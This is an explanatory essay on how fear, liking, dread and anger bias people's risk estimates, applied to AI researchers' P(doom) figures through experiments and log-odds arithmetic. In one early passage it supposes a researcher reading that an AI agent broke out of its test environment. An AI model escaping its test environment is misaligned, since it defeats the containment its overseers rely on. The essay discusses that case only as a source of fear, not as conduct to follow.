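# How researchers' emotions affect their judgment of risk

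## What an emotional bias in a risk estimate would be

People who assess a danger usually have feelings about it too. In experiments since the early 1980s, psychologists have found many ways that fear, liking, hope and mood change people's risk estimates for diseases, accidents and technologies. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have to assess the chance that the technology they study causes a catastrophe. They disagree widely about how large that chance is and how to feel about it.

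Suppose two researchers have read the same papers and seen the same experiments. One is alarmed and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, while the other is calm and puts it at 2%. This contrast alone does not show that a feeling has distorted either estimate, though each researcher may well explain the other's estimate that way.

A person's P(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes public estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, as well as the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and adds that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a "gut feeling".

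If Hinton is right about that, the number comes from the feeling with very little calculation, and there is some reason to expect bias in such a case. *Emotion and Decision Making*, a 2014 review by Lerner, Li and colleagues, describes a model in which feelings affect a judgment most when the situation is complex and unanticipated, and a forecast about machines that do not yet exist surely fits that description.

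### The feelings in question

The broadest term is affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) counts moods and emotions as forms of affect. It defines a mood as mild, lasting and not about anything in particular, and an emotion as more intense and about something.

The source of a feeling matters most for bias. An integral emotion comes from what a person is judging, while an incidental emotion comes from something else and carries over into the judgment. If a researcher is frightened by reading that an AI agent broke out of its test environment, that fear is integral. If the same researcher slept badly and is worried about a sick parent, the worry is incidental to any question about AI, though it may still be there when someone asks for a P(doom). In 1983, Johnson and Tversky published the first experiment to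 show that incidental emotion carries over to risk estimates, according to Lerner and colleagues. Participants read upbeat or distressing newspaper stories and then estimated how many people die of various causes. Those who had read the distressing stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the story.

An emotional stance lasts longer than any of these. It is a person's or group's settled way of feeling about a danger, such as alarm, hope, despair or calm. A person may be calm because they think the danger is small, or because they have equanimity. *Moving beyond Mindfulness* (2014), a paper on how to measure the effects of meditation, defines equanimity as an even-minded state or disposition toward all experiences. This definition doesn't depend on the size of a danger, so a doctor can have equanimity while telling a patient that the odds are poor. Likewise, a researcher's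 calm doesn't necessarily mean that their P(doom) is low. Whether calm or alarm is the better way to face AI risk is a separate question, which AI communities debate.

### Four judgments that fear can change

P(doom) is a probability, but a frightened person may judge more than the probability differently, including how severe the outcome would be, how much that loss matters, and what to do about it. Conventional theories of choice treat at least some of these judgments as separate. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes these theories as assuming that people assess how desirable and how likely each outcome is and then combine the two.

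In conversation, people often don't separate the four. Two researchers may both say 10% when one has in mind a collapse of civilisation and the other literal extinction. Because people use "doom" for both, the shared number hides a disagreement about severity. Even if both mean extinction, one may care mainly about the people now alive, while the other also counts every generation that would never exist. No forecast will resolve that difference in values. If they agreed on values too, one might still resign from an AI company and the other stay, because they disagree about where a worried person can do some good.

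This makes alarm a poor guide to whether somebody has inflated a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and many outsiders were horrified. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a drug. A person can be horrified by that figure without having inflated it. Drastic action is also a poor guide. The mathematician Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. A person who thinks extinction is unlikely could change careers for that reason.

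Strong feeling can also make people's responses largely insensitive to probability. Västfjäll and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted strongly to a small chance of an emotionally charged event, but hardly more strongly when the chance grew. A frightened researcher might therefore give an accurate estimate of 5% but behave just as they would at 20%, so anyone who inferred the estimate from the behaviour would get it wrong.

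A stated probability is also an imperfect measure of belief, because people don't always give one to report what they believe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) lists other uses of forecasts, including small talk, attention and reputation. Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

### Why fear and high estimates might go together

If a survey found that more frightened AI researchers gave higher risk estimates, the correlation could have several explanations. Fear may have raised the estimates. It is just as plausible that the estimates caused the fear, since most people would be frightened if they worked through the arguments and arrived at 30%. A third factor, such as an anxious temperament or long familiarity with the arguments about losing control of AI, might also produce both. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts in *Why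 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with those arguments. Finally, the correlation could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins, stays or answers. If people who are already frightened and already give high estimates take the jobs in AI safety, safety teams will look more alarmed than other teams even though nobody on them has changed their mind.

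Each of these possibilities requires different evidence. To test whether fear raises estimates, an experimenter has to change people's fear without changing the evidence they have, for instance by frightening half the participants with something unrelated. To test whether estimates cause fear, the experimenter gives half the participants a new argument or result and measures whether their fear changes with their estimates. Researchers who suspect a third factor have to measure it and compare people who are similar in that respect. To check for selection, they need to know what people felt and estimated before joining the group, and something about those who left or never replied.

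Experiments are often impossible, so it helps to question the same people repeatedly and see whether their emotions or their risk estimates change first. In *Fear, anger, and COVID-19 risk*, Sleboda, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2025) did this with Americans during the pandemic, because earlier one-off surveys had shown only that more fearful people perceived higher risk.

*On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* (van der Linden, 2014) shows how hard it is to tell from a single survey whether feelings drive perceived risk or the reverse. Van der Linden questioned 808 people in Britain and found a correlation of 0.54 between negative feeling about climate change and perceived risk. He then compared statistical models in which feeling drives perception, perception drives feeling, or each drives the other. Perception driving feeling fitted better than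 the reverse, but a loop fitted best, with path coefficients of 0.45 from feeling to perception and 0.40 from perception to feeling. In a linear loop with those values, an initial change in perceived risk grows by about 22%, since 1 / (1 − 0.45 × 0.40) ≈ 1.22. The feedback therefore amplifies differences between people only modestly, and it levels off.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. To estimate from one survey how feeling and perceived risk affect each other, van der Linden needed something that affects feeling without directly affecting perceived risk. He used respondents' knowledge of what causes climate change, but that knowledge could plausibly change their view of the risk directly. His measure of perceived risk also mixed several of the judgments distinguished above. Two of its eight questions asked how likely a threat was, most of the rest asked how serious it was,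 and one asked how concerned the respondent felt, which is close to asking about the feeling itself. He calls causal conclusions from such models tentative. His findings also concern the public's views of climate change, and whether AI researchers' fears and estimates affect each other in the same way is an open question.

### When a feeling is an error

Strong emotion is not in itself a mistake. Lerner and colleagues regard integral feelings as a legitimate input to a decision and incidental ones as irrelevant to it. They point to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain that joins emotion to thought. In gambling experiments, these patients keep choosing the riskier option, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understand that it is worse, apparently because they lack a reasonable fear.

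Integral fear can also mislead when it is out of proportion to the risk. The review's example is a person who is afraid of flying and so drives, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them. In *Emotion and Rationality*, Pham reviewed evidence from several disciplines and concluded that emotion can't be judged rational or irrational as a whole. One of his distinctions is between whether a belief is logical and accurate and whether the emotion behind it serves the person's interests or society's. Fear that doubles a researcher's risk estimate makes the estimate wrong, though it may also do some good by making them work harder on safety.

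A bias is a shift in the estimate that the evidence does not justify. It can raise or lower the estimate, and a calm person's estimate can be biased too. Gowers writes that part of him had actively resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared the moral duties that might follow. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% risk and did little about it. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that its readers become vegetarians. His calm in those years came partly from avoiding the subject, so it was not evidence that the danger was either small or large. Having now read the arguments, he still describes himself as far too uncertain to urge a position on anyone.

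### The size of a shift

It helps to put a bias into numbers, and the convenient unit is log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For 5% this is about −2.94, and for 50% it is 0. The advantage of the scale is that evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' theorem, a finding that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, whatever they were before. One can then write an emotional bias as one more term, b:

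stated log-odds = log-odds that the evidence supports + b

A bias of b = 1 raises an estimate as much as evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, even though there is no such evidence. For example, a probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Adding the bias gives −1.94, which corresponds to odds of about 0.143, or a probability of about 12.5%.

| Probability the evidence supports | Stated after a shift of −1 | Stated after a shift of +1 |
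|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |

The effect of the same bias depends on the starting estimate. It raises an estimate of 50% by 23 percentage points, which is easy to notice. It raises an estimate of 5% by fewer than eight points, but that multiplies the stated risk by two and a half. If the evidence supports 5%, an alarmed researcher with a shift of +1 will say 12.5%, a calm one with a shift of −1 will say 1.9%, and each may think the other unreasonable.

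The value of 1 is only an illustration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, a range about 1.1 wide in log-odds, so a shift of 1 would fit within it. Musk's estimate of 20% and Yampolskiy's of 99.99% are more than 10 apart. If feelings shift estimates by about 1, most of that gap must have other causes.

### An event that can happen only once

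For most forecasts, checking the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can reveal such a shift. If a forecaster says 12.5% on 200 separate occasions when the evidence supports 5%, they should expect about 25 of the events but will see about 10, a gap large enough to notice easily.

A researcher who states a P(doom) makes one forecast about one event. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts accountable for their predictions by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. Harford notes that this method is unsatisfactory for a prediction that everybody dies.

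Even without that difficulty, waiting for the outcome would settle little. If the deadline passed without a catastrophe, the researcher who said 5% would have given that outcome a probability of 95%, and the one who said 12.5% would have given it 87.5%, so the outcome would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09. About 28 separate events of this kind would have to fail to happen before the record favoured the lower estimate by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 2.5 to one, but after an extinction nobody would be left to score the estimates.

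One response is to forecast smaller harms. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI causes losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger risks from them. It is less clear how much we would learn about emotional bias, because a person who dreads extinction in particular may still forecast financial losses accurately.

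Experiments on incidental emotion avoid the problem because they do not require knowing the outcome. If an experimenter puts a random half of a group in a bad mood and that half gives higher estimates, the mood raised the estimates, whatever the true probability is. This can reveal a bias in a group, though it cannot show which member's estimate is right. Integral fear is much harder to test because it comes from the same facts that the estimate should be based on. An experimenter who makes AI seem more frightening to participants has usually also told them something about it.

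## How liking or disliking a technology changes its estimated risk

Feelings that come from the danger itself are hard to test. Psychologists partly avoid this problem by telling people something about how useful a technology is, saying nothing about its safety, and then asking how risky it is. Facts about usefulness shouldn't change the answer much. If the answer does change, the cause is probably something other than evidence about the danger, and a feeling is the leading explanation.

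The affect heuristic is the habit of judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) set out the theory in *The affect heuristic*. Over a lifetime, people come to associate good and bad feelings with images, words, sounds and ideas. When somebody asks them how risky nuclear power is, some of these come to mind, perhaps a mushroom cloud or a quiet plant beside a river, and the feelings attached to them form an overall impression almost at once. People answer from that impression because doing so is much easier than remembering and weighing accident statistics. They use the same impression to judge how beneficial nuclear power is, so a person who dislikes it will call it dangerous and not very useful, while a person who likes it will call it safe and useful.

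A gambling experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe shows how a feeling can replace a calculation. On a scale from 0 to 20, people gave a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 an average attractiveness rating of 9.4. When the experimenters added a loss of five cents in the other 29 cases, the average rose to 14.9, although the gamble was now strictly worse, with expected winnings of about $1.71 instead of $1.75. In a separate test with 96 students, 33% preferred the original gamble to a certain $2, while 61% preferred the gamble with the added loss to the $2. The explanation is that $9 on its own is neither obviously good nor bad, but next to a loss of five cents it feels like a lot. The experimenters first attributed the result to how easily people can translate a payoff into a rating, and only later to the affect heuristic.

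### Risk and benefit as opposites

If people judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology by how much they like it, they should rate riskier technologies as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a very beneficial activity may be dangerous or safe, but an activity with little benefit is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would have banned it.

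In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied attitudes to the risks and benefits of technologies. People rated nuclear power and motorcycles as high in risk and low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations as low in risk and high in benefit.

In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit using two different measures, and connected it to how a person evaluated the activity overall. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite. The gap between the two ratings was wider among people with strong views in either direction than among people who were neutral, as one would expect if the feeling produced the gap.

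These results also have another possible explanation. People asked how risky a technology is may weigh its pros and cons, perhaps carefully, and report the danger that remains after subtracting the benefits, instead of the risk alone. Finucane and colleagues designed two experiments to distinguish this explanation from the affect heuristic.

### Less time to think

Their first experiment put people under time pressure, on the theory that people with little time to analyse have to rely more on feeling. Fifty-four first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies on seven-point scales. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

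The inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure, but the size of the difference depends on the method of calculation. Across the 23 items' average ratings, the correlation was −0.80 with time pressure and −0.75 without it. When the researchers left out cigarettes and solar power, the two most extreme items, the correlations were −0.69 and −0.62. They also computed a separate correlation for each student, which averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it. That difference is about 0.45 standard deviations and fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, even on a one-sided test.

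The effect of time pressure was clearest when each item was analyzed separately. Students who rated an item as riskier tended to rate it as less beneficial, with an average correlation of −0.37 under time pressure and only −0.12 without it. For nuclear power, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07. So students who had plenty of time showed hardly any sign of judging a given technology by a single feeling. This matters because researchers can spend months on an estimate. However, the sample was small, and time pressure would strengthen any mental shortcut, including ones that have nothing to do with feeling.

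### Information about only one side

In the second and better-known experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student read about either the risks or the benefits of all three technologies, so the high-risk group learned about their dangers but not their benefits. (The paper gives the sample as 213 in one place and 219 in another; its four groups add up to 219.) The texts and results for nuclear power were as follows.

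| Group | What the text said about nuclear power | Predicted effect on the other rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Radioactive waste at every stage, failures that are hard to predict, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, plutonium for weapons | Benefit falls | Fell |
| Low risk | Accident rate like that of other power industries, federal regulators on site, no harm to health from Three Mile Island | Benefit rises | Rose |
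| High benefit | No need for fossil fuels or imported oil, almost unlimited supply, economic growth | Risk falls | Fell |
| Low benefit | A small share of the country's electricity, which other sources or energy saving could replace | Risk rises | Did not rise |

The low-risk group had just read that nuclear power is safe and, as expected, their average risk rating for it fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefit. This rise was about 0.45 standard deviations of the students' individual changes. Across all 12 combinations of group and technology, the change in the rating that the text addressed had a correlation of −0.75 with the change in the other rating.

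Many students didn't behave as the theory predicts. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The tendency is real on average, but it isn't a safe way to explain what a particular person thinks.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from Britain. The overall correlations were stronger than in the original, at −0.87 and −0.84. Reading that a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by an average of 1.01 points out of ten, and reading that it was safe raised it by 0.74. Reading that it was very beneficial lowered its risk rating by 0.62. But reading that it had little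 benefit did not raise its risk rating, which changed by −0.14. The original experiment also found no such rise for nuclear power and food preservatives, so this result is probably not due to chance.

Efendic and colleagues offer several explanations. News that a technology isn't very useful may arouse little feeling, or people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous. If the same lopsided effect holds for AI, reading about cures for diseases may make a person think AI is safer, but reading that chatbots are overrated won't make them think it is more dangerous.

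Participants in these experiments rated how "risky" a technology was rather than stating a probability, and such a rating can combine likelihood, severity and plain disapproval. A fall of 0.62 on this scale can't be converted into a shift in log-odds, so the experiments don't show whether enthusiasm about AI would lower someone's P(doom), or by how much.

### Is it really a feeling?

The original experiment and the replication changed what people knew and recorded how they then judged risk and benefit. Neither established that a feeling connected the knowledge to the judgments. Efendic and colleagues say their results could have a purely cognitive explanation, and suggest that people may just take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

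The second experiment is also consistent with the idea that people report a balance of risk and benefit. If "beneficial" means beneficial all things considered, a student who learns that nuclear power is safer should raise its benefit rating, even if feelings play no part. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, by Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), supports this reading. They reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities and found that people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them pleasure, even after allowing for expected deaths and other characteristics. They concluded that risk ratings are at least partly net ratings, with some of the benefit already subtracted.

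Another possibility is that people want to look consistent. Having just called pesticides dangerous, they may hesitate to praise them. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of explanation in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* with 575 young Swedish adults. One group rated only the risks of 64 activities, another only the benefits, and a third both. Across activities, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 when the same people gave both and −0.86 when different people did. A wish for consistency can't explain the pattern, because people who gave only one rating had nothing to be consistent with.

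However, knowledge might explain the negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit. In a follow-up, 41 university students rated taking ecstasy at an average of 6.28 for risk and 1.65 for benefit on a seven-point scale, and reading at 1.42 and 6.10. Both pairs of ratings look about right. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together assumes that society has banned whatever is dangerous and useless, but this list included cocaine, ecstasy and shoplifting. Actual risk and benefit may well be inversely related across such a list, in which case people who knew the facts and felt nothing would also produce a negative correlation.

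Comparing people's ratings of a single technology is a better test of whether feelings affect those ratings, because everyone is rating the same real risks and benefits. Differences in knowledge could still affect the ratings, since a person who has read that vaccines work has probably also read that they are safe.

### People who like to think

If the inverse relation between risk and benefit comes from a quick feeling, it should be weaker in people who stop to check their first reaction. Skagerlund and colleagues found some support for this among 41 students who took the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who did better on the test showed a weaker inverse relation, with a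 correlation of 0.44. This fell to 0.32 after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which is only just significant in such a small sample.

In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) expected a similar result but found the opposite. They surveyed 3,228 Swedes about five technologies, including pesticides, vaccination and gene technology for plants. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person says they enjoy effortful thinking. Among the 635 people who scored highest, ratings of harm and benefit to humans were negatively correlated for every technology (−0.39 to −0.60). Among the 500 who scored lowest, the correlations were positive (0.34 to 0.44). The high scorers also saw a wide gap between harm and benefit when their attitude to the technology was neutral, which is hard to explain if a strong feeling produces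 the gap.

Careful thinkers may build a more coherent case for or against a technology, so thinking would strengthen the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit rather than remove it. Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite earlier studies in which people who were better with numbers disagreed more about climate change and nuclear power.

Careless answers may explain the positive correlations among low scorers. The questionnaire had 30 statements, 18 of which expressed a dislike of thinking, and the researchers reversed the scores on those 18. A person who ticked "agree" for every statement without reading would score 84, which falls in the low group. If the same person also gave high ratings to every question about harm and benefit, while others in the group gave middling ones, the harm and benefit ratings would correlate positively. The low scorers' average ratings of both harm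 and benefit were slightly above the middle of the scale for all five technologies. Careless answers could therefore account for some of the difference between the groups, though they wouldn't explain the strong inverse relation among people who enjoy thinking.

The two Swedish studies also measured different things, so both results could be true. Skagerlund and colleagues compared each person's ratings of many activities, while Sleboda and Lagerkvist compared many people's ratings of one technology. AI researchers presumably enjoy thinking more than most people, but the larger study gives no reason to expect that this makes them judge risk and benefit independently.

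### The hazards people dread

The affect heuristic explains how a bad feeling changes a risk estimate, but not why some technologies arouse worse feelings than others. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues worked on that question from 1978 to 1987, in what they called psychometric studies of risk. They asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the risk is new, and whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers. In the largest of these studies, as Gregory and Mendelsohn describe it, 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics.

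Many of the characteristics rise and fall together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of correlated ratings with a single score. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Hazards score high on the dread factor if people see them as frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and often fatal. They score high on the unknown-risk factor if people see them as new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their harm. Dread predicted the public's views better than unknown risk did. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

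A hazard's expected deaths are more closely related to how risky people think it is than to how much they dread it. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, expected yearly deaths had a standardised coefficient of 0.37 for perceived risk but only 0.05 for dread, which is indistinguishable from zero. Threats to future generations were strongly associated with both (0.77 and 0.57). When the researchers sorted the ratings into three coarse levels as a check, expected deaths were somewhat associated with dread (0.23), but much less than with perceived risk (0.62). People therefore seem able to dread a hazard that they know kills few. Because the analysis used averages over all participants, it can't show whether a person who feels more dread than others also gives a higher risk estimate.

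An AI catastrophe would have nearly every characteristic that makes up the dread factor, and AI is also new and poorly understood. People would therefore probably find the prospect frightening whether its probability was 1% or 30%. Dreading extinction is reasonable, since those characteristics accurately describe it, but it would be a mistake to treat the dread as evidence about how likely extinction is.

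### Whether the feeling comes first

All of this assumes that people have a feeling about a hazard before they judge its risk. Psychologists argued about the order for decades. Robert Zajonc held that feelings come before thought and don't depend on it, while Richard Lazarus held that people first interpret an event and then feel something about it. Slovic and colleagues largely side with Zajonc. They cite experiments in which people saw a smiling or frowning face for 1/250 of a second, too briefly to recognise it, and then rated how much they liked a Chinese character. People liked the character more after a smile. This is good evidence that a feeling can arise without reasoning, but the experiments didn't test how people judge danger.

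Efendic and colleagues cite an experiment in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's estimates of risk. But the photographs also gave people information about floods, so emotion may not explain the increase. In a study cited by van der Linden, Kobbeltved and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly and found that risk judgments led to negative emotions over time, but negative emotions did not lead to higher risk judgments.

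Van der Linden's own climate survey supports the claim that perceived risk changes feelings more firmly than the claim that feelings change perceived risk. He compared his models with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, on which a difference of ten points counts as very strong evidence. The model in which perceived risk comes first scored 23 points better than the one in which feeling comes first. A model in which each affects the other scored best. It was only three points better than the perception-first model, although a significance test also favoured it.

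Whether the feeling or the judgment of risk comes first may depend on the hazard. Respondents who had lived through floods or other extreme weather saw climate change as a greater risk (a correlation of 0.22), but they hardly felt more negative about it (0.08). Van der Linden suggests that people in a flood fear the water, and transfer that fear to climate change only if they decide that climate change helped cause the flood. Risks from AI may work similarly. A researcher who watches an AI agent delete the wrong files will be annoyed or alarmed at once, but must judge what the failure means before that reaction can become fear of a catastrophe.

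## How fear, anger, sadness and calm change estimates

Incidental emotions can change risk estimates too, as they did in Johnson and Tversky's experiment with distressing newspaper stories. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) discusses two explanations. One is that a bad mood makes bad memories easier to recall, so a person asked about floods thinks of more disasters. The other is that people treat their mood as information. If they feel uneasy when asked how dangerous floods are, they take the feeling for a reaction to floods.

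Studies of life satisfaction support the idea that people treat mood as information. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives than people in a bad mood, but the difference shrinks or disappears if they attribute their mood to the weather. Memories alone don't seem to explain the difference, because a good mood should bring pleasant memories to mind whatever people think caused it.

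Under either explanation, any unpleasant feeling, such as fear, anger or sadness, should raise risk estimates. Later research complicated this and also suggested that a feeling can change what people do about a risk without changing their estimate of it.

### Acting on the feeling instead of the estimate

Loewenstein and colleagues proposed the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. They accept that people assess a risk by thinking about how likely and how bad the outcomes are, but argue that people also react with emotions such as worry, fear or dread when they decide. That reaction depends on things that hardly enter the assessment, such as how vividly a person can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen, and whether they have been through something like it. The feeling can therefore conflict with the assessment, and when it does, the feeling often determines behaviour.

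Many people with a phobia are afraid even though they know they have little to fear. Feelings can also affect how people value insurance. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from all causes, even though the second policy would also cover terrorism. Floods are harder to picture than terrorism, and insurers struggle to sell flood cover even at heavily subsidised prices.

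Loewenstein and colleagues also asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other taxi around and five miles left to go. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students expected to be more worried than the average student (3.71 against 3.16) and more likely to get out and walk (2.93 against 2.39). Students who saw a larger gap between themselves and the average student in worry also tended to see a larger gap in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. This is only weak support for the hypothesis, because a student who thinks drunk driving is more dangerous than others realise would both worry more and be more likely to get out.

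In *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking*, Traczyk, Sobkow and Zaleskiewicz (2015) studied the mental images behind such feelings. Sixty students imagined themselves in ten risky situations, such as putting off an urgent medical examination because of work, and wrote down their first three thoughts, which were mostly negative. Thoughts that were one point more negative on a five-point scale went with about one point more stress on a ten-point scale, and each point of stress went with 0.44 points more perceived risk. Negative thoughts also went with less willingness to take the risk, even among students who reported the same stress and perceived risk. In another of their studies, people who formed more vivid negative images gave less weight to their own risk ratings when saying what they would do. Because the first study measured everything in one sitting, it can't rule out that students felt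 stressed because they had already judged the situation dangerous.

If this account is right, a researcher's feelings can also be weaker than their estimate warrants. They might put the chance of extinction from AI at 20% but, unable to picture it concretely, carry on as before, like a household that turns down cheap flood insurance.

### A 1% chance and a 99% chance

The insensitivity to probability described earlier is called probability neglect. Rottenstreich and Hsee demonstrated it by asking some people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues give the results.

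| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | First price as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 6% |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 | 70% |

People in the experiment offered $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance. If they had valued the risk in proportion to its probability, they would have offered about ten cents to avoid the 1% chance, since 10 / 99 ≈ 0.10. The $7 they offered was roughly 70 times as much. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but only by a factor of five or six.

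The usual explanation is that people react to a mental image of the event, and the image of a shock is the same at 1% as at 99%. Physiological experiments fit this explanation. Participants waited through a countdown, knowing how likely they were to get a shock at the end. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose with the strength of the coming shock but did not depend on its probability, except when the probability was zero.

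These participants knew the probability because the experimenters had told them. In the terms used earlier, their b was zero and only the price was out of proportion. But nobody tells an AI researcher the true probability of a catastrophe. If Hinton is right that the number a researcher states is based on a gut feeling, and if that feeling is about the same at 1% as at 10%, then the number will barely change when the evidence changes. The researcher would overestimate the risk when the evidence supports a low figure and might underestimate it when the evidence supports a high one. This is an inference from the pricing experiments, which did not ask anyone to estimate a probability.

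### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency theory predicts that fear and anger have opposite effects on risk estimates, although both are unpleasant. It builds on Smith and Ellsworth's finding that people interpret events differently depending on the emotion they feel. Frightening events seem uncertain and beyond anyone's control, while infuriating events seem certain and somebody else seems to be in control and to blame. Lerner and Keltner add that people go on to interpret later, unrelated events in the same way. A frightened person therefore sees the world as unpredictable, uncontrollable and risky, while an angry person sees it as more predictable and controllable, and so less risky. Lerner and Keltner expected these interpretations to matter for risk in particular because uncertainty and lack of control also contribute to the unknown-risk and dread factors from the psychometric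 studies.

They first tested this on 97 students at the University of California. The students answered questions about how prone they were to fear and anger, then estimated how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, such as strokes, floods and brain cancer. As a reference point, they learned that car accidents kill 50,000. Fear-prone students gave higher estimates and anger-prone students gave lower ones. The test statistics correspond to partial correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, each controlling for proneness to the other emotion.

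Felt anger may not have caused the lower estimates. When the session began, the most fear-prone students were clearly more afraid than the least fear-prone, but the most anger-prone were only slightly angrier than the least anger-prone, and that difference was not statistically significant. Something else about anger-prone people, such as a habit of taking risks, might explain their low estimates.

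In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner extended the theory to choices and to emotions they induced themselves. In one study, 75 students chose between a health programme with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble with people's lives. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain outcome and angry students the gamble. In another, 601 students compared their own chances of various life events with other people's. Angry students' answers were closer to those of happy students than to those of fearful students. In a third study, of 118 people, fearful and angry participants differed much less when an event was clearly controllable or clearly uncontrollable than when it was ambiguous. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner induced fear and anger, and the two emotions again had opposite effects.

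After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other psychologists tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear raised people's risk estimates and led them to plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. This held both for emotions people already had and for those the researchers induced, and it applied to everyday risks such as catching flu. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry also favoured tougher government policies than people who were mainly afraid, even though they rated the danger as smaller. By analogy, a researcher who is furious with AI companies might demand strict regulation and still give a lower P(doom) than a frightened colleague.

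Anger doesn't make every bad event seem less likely, though. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reports four studies on the tendency of moods to make matching events seem more probable. The effect depended on the specific emotion, not just on whether it was pleasant. On this view, anger makes infuriating events seem more likely, and sadness does the same for sad ones. An angry researcher might then overestimate the chance that a company is hiding a safety problem and underestimate the chance that the problem will kill anyone.

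### A larger test of the theory

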